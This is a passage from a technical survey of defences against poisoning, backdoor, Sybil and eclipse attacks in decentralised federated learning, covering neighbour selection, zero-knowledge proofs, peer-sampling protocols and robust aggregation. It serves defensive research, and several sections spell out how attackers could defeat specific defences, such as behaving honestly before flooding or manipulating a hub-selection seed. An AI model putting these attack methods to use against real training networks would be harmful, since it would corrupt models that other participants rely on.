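SybilWall also requires every client to have at least one honest neighbour, because otherwise there is no baseline for how similar models should be. If all of a client's neighbours are Sybils with a similarity of 0.98 to one another, each has a score of 0.02. FoolsGold's rescaling step then divides every score by the largest, which raises them all to 1 and gives every Sybil full weight. Unless the client still has histories from honest clients to compare them with, eight such neighbours would supply eight-ninths of its next model. Werthenbach and Pouwelse exclude eclipse attacks from their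 study, but a selection rule that the attacker can manipulate may lead to one.

A single attacker that imitates its victim, as in SAND, evades SybilWall's similarity comparison because the comparison leaves out the victim's own model. Including that model would expose the resemblance, but an honest neighbour with similar data might look just as suspicious.

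## Checking a neighbour's claims on one's own data

A client can test a model received from a neighbour by running it on the client's own examples, and should not average it in if it gets them badly wrong. The client doesn't need to know who sent the model, whether the sender has other identities, or whether most of the network is honest. This suits open networks because the client already has the data for the test and doesn't need an authority to supply it.

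### Testing whole models

In PENS, the simplest version of this idea, each client ranks the models it receives by their loss on its own training data. Onoszko and colleagues tested it only with honest clients, but their results show that loss alone can identify neighbours with similar data. When clients had 200 or more training examples, 99.7% of the neighbours they chose shared their data distribution, and with 100 examples 95.8% did. PENS missed about 30% of the suitable clients, but missing a good partner usually does less harm than accepting a bad one.

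The same ranking should also reject crudely poisoned models, since a model full of random numbers has a high loss on anyone's data. But a PENS client always merges the best two of every ten models it receives, even if all ten are bad. If half of the clients send noise and everyone sends equally often, fewer than two of the ten models come from honest clients in about 1% of rounds. If 80% of the clients send noise, this happens in 38% of rounds. A client could protect itself by also rejecting any model with a much higher loss than its own.

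An easier attack is to send good models during the 200-round search phase and poisoned ones afterwards, when PENS no longer measures loss. With 100 clients, a given client's model reaches the victim about 20 times during the search, and the victim would merge it four times by chance. An attacker whose model is among the best two on five of those 20 occasions becomes a permanent neighbour. It can improve its odds by sending to the victim in every round, because the sender decides when and to whom it sends.

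The published algorithm also uses each client's list of neighbours only to decide where the client sends its own model, and nothing makes the client refuse models from clients that are not on the list. A secure version would need to check senders and keep testing their models throughout training. This is practical because running a model on a few hundred examples takes little compute compared with training it. The tests could still miss backdoors, which is one reason Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) give in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* for why test accuracy is an unreliable guide to quality.

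PENS also requires a client to receive a whole model before judging it, which is slow when there are thousands of candidates. TPFed, the system by Li and colleagues, lets clients choose neighbours based on short published claims, then checks the chosen neighbours' claims.

### How TPFed selects and checks neighbours

Random projections are a standard way to build the locality-sensitive hash that each TPFed client publishes. For each bit, all clients use the same random direction, and each records whether its parameter vector points towards or away from it. Two vectors at an angle θ differ in any given bit with probability θ/π. With a 64-bit hash, vectors at right angles have a Hamming distance (the number of differing bits) of about 32. A distance of four suggests an angle of about 11 degrees, or a cosine similarity of 0.98.

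The estimate is rough, since a distance expected to be four bits typically varies by about two bits either way. It also takes memory and computing power to produce. Rabbani, Bornstein and Huang (2023), in *Large-Scale Distributed Learning via Private On-Device Locality-Sensitive Hashing*, describe repeated random projections of a whole layer as impractical for devices with little of either.

A similar model may still be a poor one, so TPFed clients also rank the neighbours they have worked with, from lowest loss to highest. Each client first publishes a hash of its ranking and later reveals the ranking itself, which the others check against the hash. This procedure, known as commit and reveal, stops a client from adjusting its ranking after seeing the others, but it doesn't stop a client from lying. If ten clients rank one of the attacker's identities and six of them are the attacker's Sybils,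 that identity can have a ranking score of 0.6 even if its model is useless.

Each unit of distance multiplies a candidate's selection weight by exp(−γ). In WPFed, the earlier version, Ye and colleagues tried values of γ from 0.01 to 1,000 and got their best results with γ = 1 on all three datasets. If the distance is a count of bits, each additional bit at γ = 1 cuts a candidate's weight by 63%. A candidate at distance 3 with a ranking score of 0.5 would then outrank one at distance 4 with a perfect score.

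To catch forged hashes, the client sends the inputs from its reference data to each chosen neighbour, which returns its model's predictions. The client also trains on these predictions, by choosing parameters that minimise

α · (loss on its own data) + (1 − α) · ‖its predictions − the neighbours' average predictions‖²

where the second term covers the reference data. Training one model to match the predictions of others is called knowledge distillation. The setting α = 0.6, which gave the best accuracy, puts somewhat more weight on the client's own data. Because the client needs the predictions for training anyway, the check requires no further exchange.

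Suppose a client's 64-bit hash differs from a neighbour's in four places. The neighbour is in effect claiming a distance of 4/64, or about 0.06. The client compares this with the divergence it measures from the predictions, allowing a tolerance of, say, 0.15. If it measures 0.40, the discrepancy is 0.34, so it treats the hash as forged, ignores the predictions and bans the neighbour. If it measures 0.12, the discrepancy is 0.06 and the neighbour passes.

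### What the tests found

In Ye and colleagues' forged-hash test, the attackers controlled half of one client's potential neighbours. From round 50, they published hashes close to the target's and sent harmful updates once the target had chosen them as neighbours. The target's performance fell only without the check, so the test isolates the check's effect well. But the test covers only one attack on one client, and the attackers did not try to send predictions that would pass the check.

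In a second experiment, some clients behaved honestly for 50 rounds and then reset their models to random starting values every three rounds. The honest clients' performance hardly changed when 20% or 40% of clients were malicious. At 60%, it fluctuated but continued to improve. In ProxyFL, a system without these defences, honest clients did worse, and the damage grew with the number of attackers.

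Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to neighbour selection, since a client that keeps resetting its model performs badly and few others will choose it. However, the attack was mild. Attackers that made up 60% of the network could also have ranked one another first and outvoted the honest clients, and a backdoor attacker would have no reason to reset its model.

They also measured how much the hashes and rankings contributed when nobody was attacking. The two medical datasets contain heart recordings, used to detect sleep apnoea, and brain recordings, used to identify stages of sleep. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

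| Dataset | Training alone | Full WPFed | Without hashes | Without rankings | Random neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 87.7 | 94.0 | 93.0 | 92.9 | 92.2 |
| Sleep apnoea | 91.1 | 91.6 | 90.9 | 91.1 | 90.5 |
| Sleep stages | 83.7 | 85.0 | 84.3 | 84.5 | 83.9 |

Removing both signals lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points. On MNIST, clients with random neighbours kept most of the benefit of collaborating. On the apnoea data, they did slightly worse than clients that trained alone, but the full system beat training alone by only half a point, which is about as much as its accuracy varied between runs. The MNIST figures are also hard to interpret. Ye and colleagues describe ten clients, so each can have at most nine neighbours, but they give 12 as the best number. If every client used all the others, the hashes and rankings would not have affected the choice of neighbours.

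The later version by Li and colleagues has a 1.25-fold overhead, so overhead is a smaller objection to TPFed than doubt about what its check measures.

### What the check measures

Li and colleagues call the reference data public in one place and private in another. The defence against forgers relies on secrecy, but the neighbour must receive the reference inputs to answer, so only the labels and the target's own predictions can stay secret. In the MNIST experiments, even the labels were publicly available, because the reference images came from MNIST's standard test set.

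An attacker may also be able to obtain the predictions by asking the target for them. Any client can choose the target as a neighbour and send it inputs. The attacker could send back the images it received from the target a round earlier, and the target would reply with its own predictions on them. A client could refuse requests that contain its reference examples, but the attacker could alter the images slightly, or use many other requests to train an imitation of the target's model that would pass the check.

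A more basic problem is that the algorithm, as written, computes the neighbour's loss against the true labels instead of comparing the neighbour's predictions with the client's. This loss measures accuracy more than similarity, so the check can reject an honest neighbour and accept a forger. For example, the sleep-stage data have three classes (awake, REM sleep and non-REM sleep). An honest neighbour that is right 85% of the time, always gives its answer a probability of 0.85 and divides the rest equally between the other two classes has a loss of 0.53. If its true hash implies a distance of 0.06, it fails the check in the earlier example by a wide margin. A forger with an accurate model and a loss of 0.12 passes, even if its model is nothing like the client's.

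Comparing the two sets of predictions would fit the stated purpose better, but a hash distance and a divergence between predictions are on different scales. Two neural networks can also make identical predictions with very different parameters, for example if the same hidden units appear in a different order. The tolerance must therefore be wide enough to avoid rejecting honest clients, which also makes forgery easier.

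Measuring accuracy has some value as a defence and may be better than verifying the hash, because an attacker can pass only by supplying correct predictions on the examples tested. Its value depends on whether those examples represent the client's own task. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the medical reference data was 20% of the data from all patients, pooled and then divided among the clients. Each client therefore tested its neighbours on examples from the whole population, even though it wanted a model for one patient. A real system built this way would also need patients to give up a fifth of their recordings.

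A client could use its own private examples instead, but under TPFed it would then send their inputs to neighbours it doesn't yet trust. PENS avoids this because the client runs the test itself. However, the test requires clients to share their parameters, which also reveal information about their data.

### Proving a claim about private data

A neighbour's claims are harder to check in DAC, because the client choosing a neighbour can't repeat a calculation made on the candidate's data. One possible solution is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it.

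The candidate would first commit to its data. According to *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026), a commitment must be binding, so that the sender cannot later claim to have committed to something else, and hiding, so that nobody can tell what the value is. Hiding requires the sender to mix in a random number. The ranking commitments in WPFed are plain hashes with no random number, so they hide little. Anyone who knows a client's eight neighbours can hash all 40,320 possible orderings and find the right one before the client reveals it.

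In DAC, candidate *k* would first publish a commitment to its data. Client *i* would then send its model, and *k* would reply with the loss and a proof that the committed data produce that loss. Client *i* could check the proof without seeing the data. A candidate whose data give a loss of 2 could no longer report 0.25.

A DAC candidate should commit to its images and labels before it sees the client's model. In the histogram protocol, a client similarly has to commit to its value before it receives the server's share of the randomness, and later proves that it computed its report from the same value. A candidate that saw the model first could label some images with the model's own predictions, commit to them and truthfully prove a loss close to zero. Committing early makes this harder but does not prevent it. A candidate that received the client's model in an earlier round could use that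 model's predictions as labels, and the current model would probably still give the same predictions for most of the images.

A proof of this kind can establish that the arithmetic is right without establishing that the data are real. Tan and colleagues therefore assume that someone has authenticated the dataset, and they exclude attackers that can choose or forge it. An outside body might sign a hospital's records, but there is no obvious equivalent for the photographs on a phone. Relying on such a body also brings back some of the central authority that testing was supposed to make unnecessary.

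*Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023) considers claims about the make-up of training data, which could include the similarity that DAC is meant to estimate. In one method, the verifier trains a classifier to recognise the claimed property from the parameters of a model's first layer. In another, the data owner splits its data into secret shares and sends them to two servers run by different companies. Clients in a network without servers would have to find two companies that they all trust not to combine the shares.

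### Tying the claim to the model

Even a true similarity score computed on authenticated data would not protect a DAC client from a poisoned model. The score measures how the client's model performs on the candidate's data, so the candidate could prove the score honestly and then send a poisoned model. A useful proof has to be about the model that the client will receive.

*Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of check to systems with a server. The server trains a benchmark model on a small clean dataset and sends it to every client. Each client returns a hash of its own model and a proof of that model's cosine similarity to the benchmark. The server asks only the highest-ranked clients for their models and checks that each one matches its hash, so a client cannot prove one model's similarity and then send a different one.

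A decentralised client could use its own model as the benchmark, which would prevent forged similarity. But it would have to send that model to every candidate, and a SAND attacker needs that model to build its imitation. The client could also calculate the similarity itself once a candidate's model arrived, so the proof would mainly save it from downloading models that it then rejected.

Other proofs concern accuracy. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025) has clients prove that a committed model reaches its claimed accuracy on a public dataset, and any client on the network can check the proof. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) does something similar for language models, proving that committed weights give a claimed score on public text. These proofs could replace self-reported rankings, which would stop Sybils from voting a bad model to the top. However,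 a backdoored model may still score well, and an attacker can raise its score by training on the public examples.

A proof of training goes further by showing that a model came from a prescribed training procedure. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines it as a proof that the prover knows a dataset from which that procedure produces the model. This would rule out sending random values or multiplying an update by ten, but not training correctly on poisoned examples.

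The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a more flexible system called ZkAudit, in which a model's owner commits to both its training data and its weights, and auditors can later request proofs about either. To find a backdoor this way, an auditor would already have to suspect a particular trigger. For example, an auditor who suspected a white square in one corner could request the number of training images that have one.

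### What the proofs cost

Proving that a calculation was done correctly takes far longer than doing it. Tan and colleagues estimate that proving every step of 150 epochs of training would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years, for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. They propose instead proving a measure based on how stable the finished model's loss remains when its parameters change slightly. In their experiments, this measure could be used to detect backdoored models that test accuracy had not revealed, and the proof took 89 minutes. A client that had to produce one in each of 100 rounds would still need six days.

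Much smaller figures have been reported for easier tasks. In *ZKP-FedEval*, Commey, Appiah and colleagues (2025) had clients prove that their loss on a shared model was below a threshold, which is close to what DAC needs. On MNIST, clients took less than half a second to produce a proof, and checking each one took about a third of a second. Their protocol description includes a proof of the loss calculation, but they acknowledge that the version they built verifies only the comparison with the threshold. A dishonest client could therefore enter any number below the threshold as its loss.

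Wang and colleagues did prove that the similarity calculation itself was done correctly, with proofs of only 128 bytes. But the time to produce a proof rose considerably with model size, and the largest model they benchmarked had 4,096 parameters, about half as many as the single-layer network Werthenbach and Pouwelse used for MNIST. They also assumed that clients train honestly, and their experiments on choosing clients included noisy data but no clients that lied.

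*ByzSFL* (2025) describes earlier proofs for federated learning as limited to small statements, such as that a number lies within a range. One reason is that models use floating-point numbers while these proof systems work with integers, so clients must convert every value and may lose precision.

Both federated systems also use Groth16, a proof method that needs a trusted party to generate its keys. Anyone who kept the secret values from that step could forge proofs for false claims. Commey and colleagues mention alternatives that avoid this step, but these typically produce proofs that are larger or slower to check.

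## Choosing neighbours at random and changing them often

All the checks described so far examine something the candidate supplies, and an attacker can try to supply something that passes. A client that picks its neighbours at random needs nothing from the candidates, so sending it a copy of its own model, a forged code or a false loss does not affect the choice. An attacker who controls one client therefore gets no more than one client's share of the neighbour places.

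However, the receiver has to make the draw. In the random gossip that Onoszko and colleagues used as a baseline, senders pick the receivers, so a dishonest sender can pick the same victim every time. It is safer for each client to fetch models only from clients it has drawn itself.

### Partly random choice

Jeter and colleagues, who devised the SAND attack, suggest two ways to use randomness as a defence against it, but tested neither. The first is to add randomness to the selection rule while keeping neighbours fairly similar. The second is to reshuffle neighbours after a set number of epochs. They expect frequent reshuffling to weaken attacks but destabilise the network, and infrequent reshuffling to give attackers more opportunities.

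A little randomness would not help much. Suppose a client in a network of 100 takes five neighbours per round, and an imitator always gets a place when the client chooses by similarity. If the client chooses at random in half of the rounds, the imitator still gets a place in about 53% of all rounds. If it chooses at random in 90% of them, the imitator gets a place in about 15%, compared with 5% when every choice is random. In the simplified calculation given earlier for SAND, ten merges moved the victim 84% of the way to the backdoored model, so 15 rounds in 100 could be enough.

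Reshuffling mainly changes how the attacker's rounds are spread out. If the client draws new neighbours at random every round, a lone attacker gets about five scattered rounds in 100. If it draws them every 20 rounds, the attacker has only a 23% chance of being chosen in those 100 rounds, but once chosen it stays for 20 rounds in a row. In the same simplified calculation, five merges take a victim 60% of the way and 20 take it 97%. Honest training between scattered merges undoes some of the damage, which is another reason to change neighbours often. However, the SAND results under random gossip showed that even scattered merges can be enough to plant a backdoor.

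Another compromise is to draw a few candidates at random and choose the most similar of them, as PENS does in its search phase. With ten candidates and two neighbour places, a single perfect imitator among 99 other clients is chosen in about 10% of rounds instead of every round. This works only while attackers are rare. If they make up 30% of the candidates and all imitate the victim well, they take both places in 85% of rounds, compared with 9% if the client fills the places at random.

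### How an attacker fills the candidate lists

Choosing neighbours at random is fair only if the list they are drawn from is fair. In a peer sampling protocol, each client keeps a short list of other clients' identifiers, called its view. Clients renew their views every round using two kinds of message. In a push, a client sends its own identifier to a client in its view. In a pull, it asks another client for its view and copies identifiers from it. Ideally, every client is equally likely to appear in every view. *Secure peer sampling* points out that existing protocols neglected security, which let Byzantine clients bias the selection.

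The attacker can flood the network by pushing its identifiers far more often than honest clients push theirs. It can also answer every pull with only malicious identifiers. The second method is powerful because the bias compounds. Suppose 10% of the entries in honest clients' views are malicious, and every client replaces its whole view with pulled identifiers. A tenth of the pulls reach attackers and return only malicious identifiers, while the rest return honest clients' views, which are 10% malicious. The malicious share becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% after one round, then rises to 34%, 57%, 81% and 97% in the following rounds.

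When attackers hold 100% of the places in a victim's view, the victim is eclipsed. *AUPE* (Mukam, Bruneau-Queyreix and Réveillère, 2026) cites an attack of this kind on Bitcoin, in which attackers control all of a victim's connections and show it a false version of the blockchain. In decentralised learning, an attacker can do harm with a much smaller share of the view, because each extra place is another chance to send a poisoned model.

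### How Brahms limits flooding

Bortnikov, Gurevich and colleagues (2009), in *Brahms*, designed a protocol that most later work builds on or compares itself with. Each Brahms client keeps a view and a separate sample list. A round has four steps:

1. The client pushes its identifier to some members of its view and asks others for their views.
2. It passes every identifier it receives through its sample list.
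3. If it has received more pushes than expected, it keeps its old view for the round.
4. Otherwise, it builds a new view from three sources: identifiers pushed to it, identifiers it pulled, and identifiers from the sample list.

Sending the same identifier repeatedly does not help an attacker get into the sample list. Each place in the list has its own hash function, which turns each identifier into a fixed number that looks random. The place holds the identifier with the lowest number so far. If honest client A scores 0.17 at one place and attacker X scores 0.35, X can send its identifier a thousand times and will score 0.35 each time, so A stays. Once a client has received every identifier in the network at least once, each identifier is equally likely to hold any given place.

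The rest of the view is more exposed. Brahms assumes a limit on how fast clients can push, such as a computing puzzle or a virtual currency. Blocking updates after too many pushes slows down an attack on a single victim. Mixing pushes with pulls also helps, because honest clients never push false identifiers but may pass some on when others pull from them. If these measures fail, the sample list can still protect the client, because the attacker can no longer isolate the client once the list permanently holds one honest identifier.

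Even a client that avoids isolation can have mostly malicious neighbours. Mukam and colleagues simulated 10,000 clients with views of 160 identifiers for 200 rounds. When attackers made up 24% of the clients, they filled 71% of the places in Brahms views, and at 28% they filled 80%. Such a client can still receive a message from the honest part of the network, but most of the models it averages will be malicious.

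### BASALT and trusted hardware

*BASALT* (2021) aims to prevent over-representation in networks that anyone can join. Some blockchain platforms select peers by how much currency they have staked, which excludes participants without a significant stake. BASALT instead fills the whole view using the lowest-hash rule that Brahms uses for its sample list. To keep the view changing, clients regularly replace some of the hash functions, and each affected place then goes to the peer with the lowest hash under the new function.

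BASALT resists flooding better than Brahms when attackers are few. In the AUPE simulations, it became less effective once attackers exceeded 20% of the clients. Above 24%, attackers filled more than 90% of the places in its views, and it did worse than Brahms.

RAPTEE, another extension of Brahms, relies on some clients having trusted hardware, a protected area of the processor whose code the machine's owner cannot alter. These clients can prove to one another what code they are running. They exchange identifiers freely with one another but limit what they take from ordinary clients, whose views are more likely to be polluted. This makes them a source of cleaner views for everyone else. Mukam and colleagues put RAPTEE's improvement over Brahms at up to 21% when 10% of clients have trusted hardware and 10% are Byzantine. However, participants have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

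### Counting suspicious identifiers

AUPE, which Mukam and colleagues first presented in 2024, uses the flood itself as evidence. Each client counts how often it has received every identifier and makes frequent ones less likely to enter its view. An identifier passes into a small pool with probability

smallest count / this identifier's count

and the client fills the pushed and pulled parts of its view from the pool. If the rarest identifier has arrived five times and an attacker's 50 times, each new copy of the attacker's has a 10% chance of entering the pool.

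When 26% of nodes were attackers, this lowered their share of the view from 77% under Brahms to 46%, without trusted hardware. Mukam and colleagues report that the pushed and pulled parts of AUPE's views were 31% and 30% malicious. If the three parts were the same size, as in their settings, the sample-list part must have been 77% malicious, compared with about 43% for Brahms. This is puzzling, because they say that AUPE improved that part as well.

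Trusted clients can also average their counts with one another, which lets them recognise over-represented identifiers sooner. The full system reduced the malicious share of views by up to 60% relative to Brahms when attackers made up less than 24% of clients. With 30% attackers, the reduction was 20% when one client in ten was trusted and 34% when three in ten were. With 40% attackers there was no reduction, despite the claim in the paper's summary that AUPE limits the attack even then.

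An attacker can defeat the counts by behaving honestly at first. Mukam, Bruneau-Queyreix and Reveillere (2026), in *Hopper*, tested this on 1,000 clients with views of 20. The attackers behaved honestly for 10,000 rounds, by which time each client had received about 200,000 identifiers, or roughly 200 copies of each. If the attackers then push their identifiers ten times as often as honest ones appear, an attacker's identifier will have a count of 250 when an honest one has 205. It looks only 1.2 times as common, so AUPE barely penalises it. In the test, with 20% attackers, their share of AUPE's views jumped from 20% to about 68% and was still above 20% after another 10,000 rounds, which is almost a week at one round a minute.

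Hopper forgets old evidence. It stores approximate counts in a fixed amount of memory, 500 bytes in the tests, and halves them all whenever that memory fills up. A long period of good behaviour then counts for less and less. Under the same delayed attack, Hopper settled within a few hundred rounds, with these results:

| Attackers' share of clients | Attackers' share of Hopper's views |
|---|---|
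| 10% | About 10% |
| 20% | About 26% |
| 30% | About 47% |
| 40% | About 70% |

Trusted clients reduced the initial peak by between 1.5% and 38%, but made little lasting difference. Attackers can also identify them, because their views contain fewer malicious identifiers than other clients' views do. When 30% of the clients were trusted, an attacker that could see everyone's views found about three-quarters of them, but about a third of the clients it picked out were ordinary ones.

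Mukam and colleagues did not train models in either study, and they leave open whether cleaner views make an application more robust.

### What a biased list does to a training round

Suppose a client draws ten neighbours independently and attackers fill a share *p* of its view. The chance that at least six of the ten are malicious is

P = Σ_{k=6…10} C(10, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(10−k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* neighbours out of ten. At *p* = 0.3 this is about 4.7%, and at *p* = 0.5 about 38%. Raising the attackers' share from 30% to 50% therefore makes a malicious majority eight times as likely.

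The next table applies the formula to the simulated views. The Hopper figures come from a separate simulation, and all the figures are calculated as if every client had the average view.

| Method of sampling | Attackers' share of clients | Attackers' share of views | Chance of a malicious majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly fair | 26% | 26% | 2.4% |
| AUPE, no trusted clients | 26% | 46% | 28% |
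| Brahms | 26% | 77% | 94% |
| BASALT | 26% | Over 90% | Over 99% |
| Perfectly fair | 30% | 30% | 4.7% |
| Hopper, delayed attack | 30% | 47% | 31% |

Even with fair sampling, a client sometimes draws a majority of malicious neighbours. With 30% attackers, a client that draws ten neighbours per round has a 4.7% chance of this in any one round and a 99% chance of it happening at least once in 100 rounds. Drawing 20 neighbours cuts the risk per round to 1.7%. However, if attackers already fill half of the client's view, drawing 20 instead of ten raises the risk per round slightly, to 41%, because exact ties become less common.

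Random choice will sometimes leave a client without an honest majority of neighbours, and a rule that relies on one will then fail. A single failure can do serious damage if nothing limits the size of the malicious models. The client needs a sampler that keeps the attackers' share low in every round, and a way to decide how many of its neighbours to distrust.

### GRANITE's memory of identifiers

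In *GRANITE*, Belal, Maouche and colleagues (2025) combine the two. They argue that earlier samplers suit message delivery, where honest clients only need to be connected eventually. In training, a temporary surge of attackers can send poisoned models into the network, and honest clients then pass on the damage. BASALT limits the attackers' share only on average, so such surges still happen.

GRANITE clients remember every identifier they have received. As in BASALT, they fill each place in the view with the identifier that has the lowest hash, but they choose from their whole history, so repeatedly sending them identifiers they already know has no effect. They frequently change their hash functions to get new neighbours. The attacker's only advantage is that honest clients may learn its identifiers before one another's, and this advantage disappears as the history fills up.

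Belal and colleagues calculate how quickly that happens in the worst case, where every honest client knows all *B* Byzantine identifiers from the start. Let *H* be the number of honest clients and C(t) the expected number of honest identifiers that a client knows by round *t*. The malicious share of its view is then

q(t) = B / (B + C(t))

C(t) = H − (H − C(0)) · e^(−αt/H)

where α is the rate at which honest identifiers arrive, including repeats. As C(t) approaches H, q(t) falls towards the attackers' true share of the network.

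In one example, 90 of 300 clients are Byzantine, each client starts with 21 honest identifiers, and each view holds 20. The formulas give a malicious share of 81% at the start, 55% after 20 rounds and 34% after 100. In the experiments, the share fell faster and came close to the attackers' true share of 30% within about 20 rounds. Even when attackers could send identifiers to every honest client in their views each round, the early share was about 32%, roughly half the calculated bound.

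### GRANITE's adaptive threshold

The second part of GRANITE sets how many neighbours a client should treat as malicious. The client passes this number, *b*, to a robust aggregation rule, which discards or limits the most suspicious models. The client lets poisoned models through if *b* is too low and throws away useful ones if it is too high.

With *v* neighbours, the client expects *m* = v · q(t) of them to be malicious, and it has to allow for bad luck. It chooses a tolerated failure rate κ and applies a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a random count is likely to exceed its average. With L = ln(1/κ), the threshold works out as

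b = m + (L + √(L² + 8mL)) / 2

but never more than v − 1. The guarantee is that, in any given round, a client has at least *b* malicious neighbours with probability no higher than κ, as long as the cap doesn't apply. In a network of 270 honest clients, κ = 0.001 still allows up to 27 failures over 100 rounds. It is also a guarantee about neighbours only. Belal and colleagues leave a proof that training converges to future work.

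For 20 neighbours and κ = 0.001, a malicious share of 10% gives a threshold of 12. At 30% the formula gives 19.2, which the cap reduces to 19, so the client fully trusts one model out of 20. The threshold can't adapt in this case, because the estimated share never falls below 30%.

This is much more cautious than necessary. If the neighbours are independent draws, as the method already assumes, a direct calculation shows that the number of malicious ones exceeds seven at a 10% share, or 13 at a 30% share, less than once in 1,000 rounds. Thresholds of seven and 13 would therefore be enough, and the client would keep many more honest models.

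### How GRANITE performed

The tests used 300 clients with 20 neighbours each, training on MNIST digits or Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records. Byzantine clients, which made up 10% or 30% of the network, flooded the sampler and sent poisoned models meant to stop training from working. They created these models with two attacks: Fall of Empires (FOE), which pushes against the direction of the honest clients' average, and A Little Is Enough (ALIE), which makes smaller, less noticeable changes.

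GRANITE reached an F1 score of 93% on MNIST when 10% of clients were Byzantine and used FOE. F1 combines the share of a class's examples that a model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. A version of BASALT that distrusted all but one neighbour reached 91%, while versions that distrusted 8 or 12 failed.

With 30% Byzantine clients, the difference was much larger. Under ALIE, the cautious version of BASALT learned nothing for dozens of rounds, climbed to 67%, then fell to 0.1% within 16 rounds. This was partly because honest clients lost connection to one another. After 40 rounds, 60% of them could no longer be reached by all the others. GRANITE kept learning, although its results depended on the aggregation rule. Belal and colleagues describe its convergence as near-optimal in all settings, but in at least one test on Purchase100, with 30% Byzantine clients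 using FOE, only one of three rules still performed well.

They also tested the memory with fixed thresholds instead of the adaptive one, using MNIST with 10% Byzantine clients. A threshold of four failed. With a threshold of eight, the model learned slowly at first but eventually did as well as the full system, and with 12 it matched the full system throughout. The adaptive formula also settles at 12 when κ = 0.001, so the experiment shows no gain in accuracy from adapting. Adapting removes the need to find the right threshold by trial and error, but someone still has to supply the number of Byzantine clients or an upper limit on it.

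The claim that GRANITE works on graphs "up to 9 times sparser" than theory requires is based on a worst case in which all 90 Byzantine clients could appear in one view. One of the aggregation rules would then in theory need a threshold of 180, and therefore more than 180 neighbours, whereas GRANITE used 20. For the other rule, the graph was 4.6 times sparser than theory requires at 30% Byzantine clients and 1.6 times sparser at 10%.

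None of these tests included a backdoor. Belal and colleagues accept heavy exposure in the early rounds because training can recover from attacks that only damage the model, but a backdoor learned in those rounds might persist.

### Networks with randomly chosen hubs

Some systems randomise the hubs instead of each client's neighbours. In the Elevator protocol, clients agree on a few hubs that they all connect to, and the federated learning system HEAL uses these hubs to combine models. An attacker that becomes a hub is every client's neighbour.

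*LIFT* (Legheraba, Rachdi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Elevator's hubs are easy to capture. Clients choose as hubs the identifiers that appear most often in their neighbours' lists, so attackers can become hubs by listing one another. In a network of 1,000 clients with ten hubs, attackers that made up 1% of the clients won 1.34 hubs on average. At about 2% they began to take over systematically, and at 5% they held all ten. When each attacker listed only itself, they won only 0.95 hubs at 5%.

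LIFT lets the hubs form, then replaces them all in round 100. Every honest client combines the current hubs' identifiers into a seed for a random number generator and uses it to pick ten new hubs, so they all pick the same ones. With 5% attackers, this left 0.34 malicious hubs out of 9.58. With 10%, the attackers gradually returned and ended with 3.19 of 7.82 hubs, or 41%. With 15%, they ended with 63% of the hubs.

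The replacement may also be less random than it looks, because attackers that hold all the hubs before round 100 control the seed. There are about ten billion ways to choose ten hubs from 50 attackers, and about one in 19,000 of them would produce a seed that gives attackers at least half of the new hubs. If the attackers could steer the first stage precisely enough, they could search for such a combination on an ordinary computer. Legheraba and colleagues did not test this attack. They write in their summary that LIFT uses a cryptographically secure generator, but the version they built uses Java's default one. A better generator would not help if the attackers can choose its seed. A seed that no group of clients could influence would be safer.

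### What random choice costs

Clients that choose at random give up the benefit of well-matched neighbours. In the experiments already described, this usually lowered accuracy by about one to eight percentage points, although random gossip did better than evidence-based rules when candidates were hard to tell apart. The loss can be much larger where clients fall into distinct groups whose models perform poorly when averaged together.

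The GRANITE tests provide little evidence about such cases because their clients' data differed only mildly. If the data were split in the usual way, a typical MNIST client would have between about 6% and 14% of its images in any one class. A client that wants a personal model may therefore need to rank its random candidates by similarity and accept the risk from imitators.

Changing neighbours also exposes a client's model to more parties. If each of 100 clients fetches five random models per round, about 64 of the 99 others will have received a given client's model after 20 rounds, and nearly all of them after 100. On a fixed graph where each client has five neighbours, only five would ever receive it. But with random neighbours, each recipient sees the model in about one round in 20 instead of every round, which makes it harder to isolate what the client's own data contributed. Belal and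 colleagues cite research suggesting that changing graphs reveal less to curious clients overall. This gives some protection against attacks that follow a victim over time, but not against an attacker that can learn what it wants from a single copy of the finished model.

Sybils are harder to deal with because these protocols give each identifier, rather than each person, an equal chance of being chosen. Among 70 honest clients, 30 Sybils would fill 30% of the places under fair sampling, 70 would fill half and 280 would fill 80%. The chance that most of a client's ten neighbours were malicious would then be 4.7%, 38% and 97% respectively. GRANITE's threshold offers limited protection against such an increase. If its designers expected 10% attackers but Sybils filled half of each view, more than 12 of a client's 20 neighbours would be malicious in about 13% of rounds.

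AUPE and Hopper rely on the limits that Brahms assumes, GRANITE excludes Sybils from its threat model, and LIFT requires identifiers that nobody can choose or change. All four therefore need something like the identity gates described earlier. *Foiling Sybils with HAPS in Permissionless Systems* instead proposes a sampler based on network addresses, which uses the structure of wide-area networks to resist Sybils in systems that anyone can join. Such a sampler could make extra identities less useful to an attacker with only a few addresses, but an attacker that controls machines in many networks would be harder to exclude.

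## Limiting what any neighbour can do

None of the defences described so far keeps every attacker out of a client's neighbourhood. A hospital with a valid credential can poison its own updates, an imitator can pass a similarity test, and even fair random sampling sometimes gives a client a malicious majority. The client therefore also needs a robust aggregation rule.

Medians and Krum limit each neighbour's influence by comparing neighbours' models with one another, so they generally need most of the neighbours to be honest. A client with only a few neighbours can't rely on that. But it can trust its own model, and several newer designs use that model as their reference point.

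### Clipping around the client's own model

Lie He, Sai Praneeth Karimireddy and Martin Jaggi proposed self-centred clipping in 2022, originally under the name ClippedGossip. The client takes the difference between each neighbour's model and its own, shortens any difference that is longer than a set radius τ, and adds the weighted results to its own model:

w_i(new) = w_i + Σ_j W_ij · clip(w_j − w_i, τ)

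clip(z, τ) = z · min(1, τ / ‖z‖)

Here W_ij is the weight that client *i* gives neighbour *j*, and ‖z‖ is the length of the vector z. Neighbour *j* can move client *i*'s model by at most W_ij · τ in one round, however extreme its own model is.

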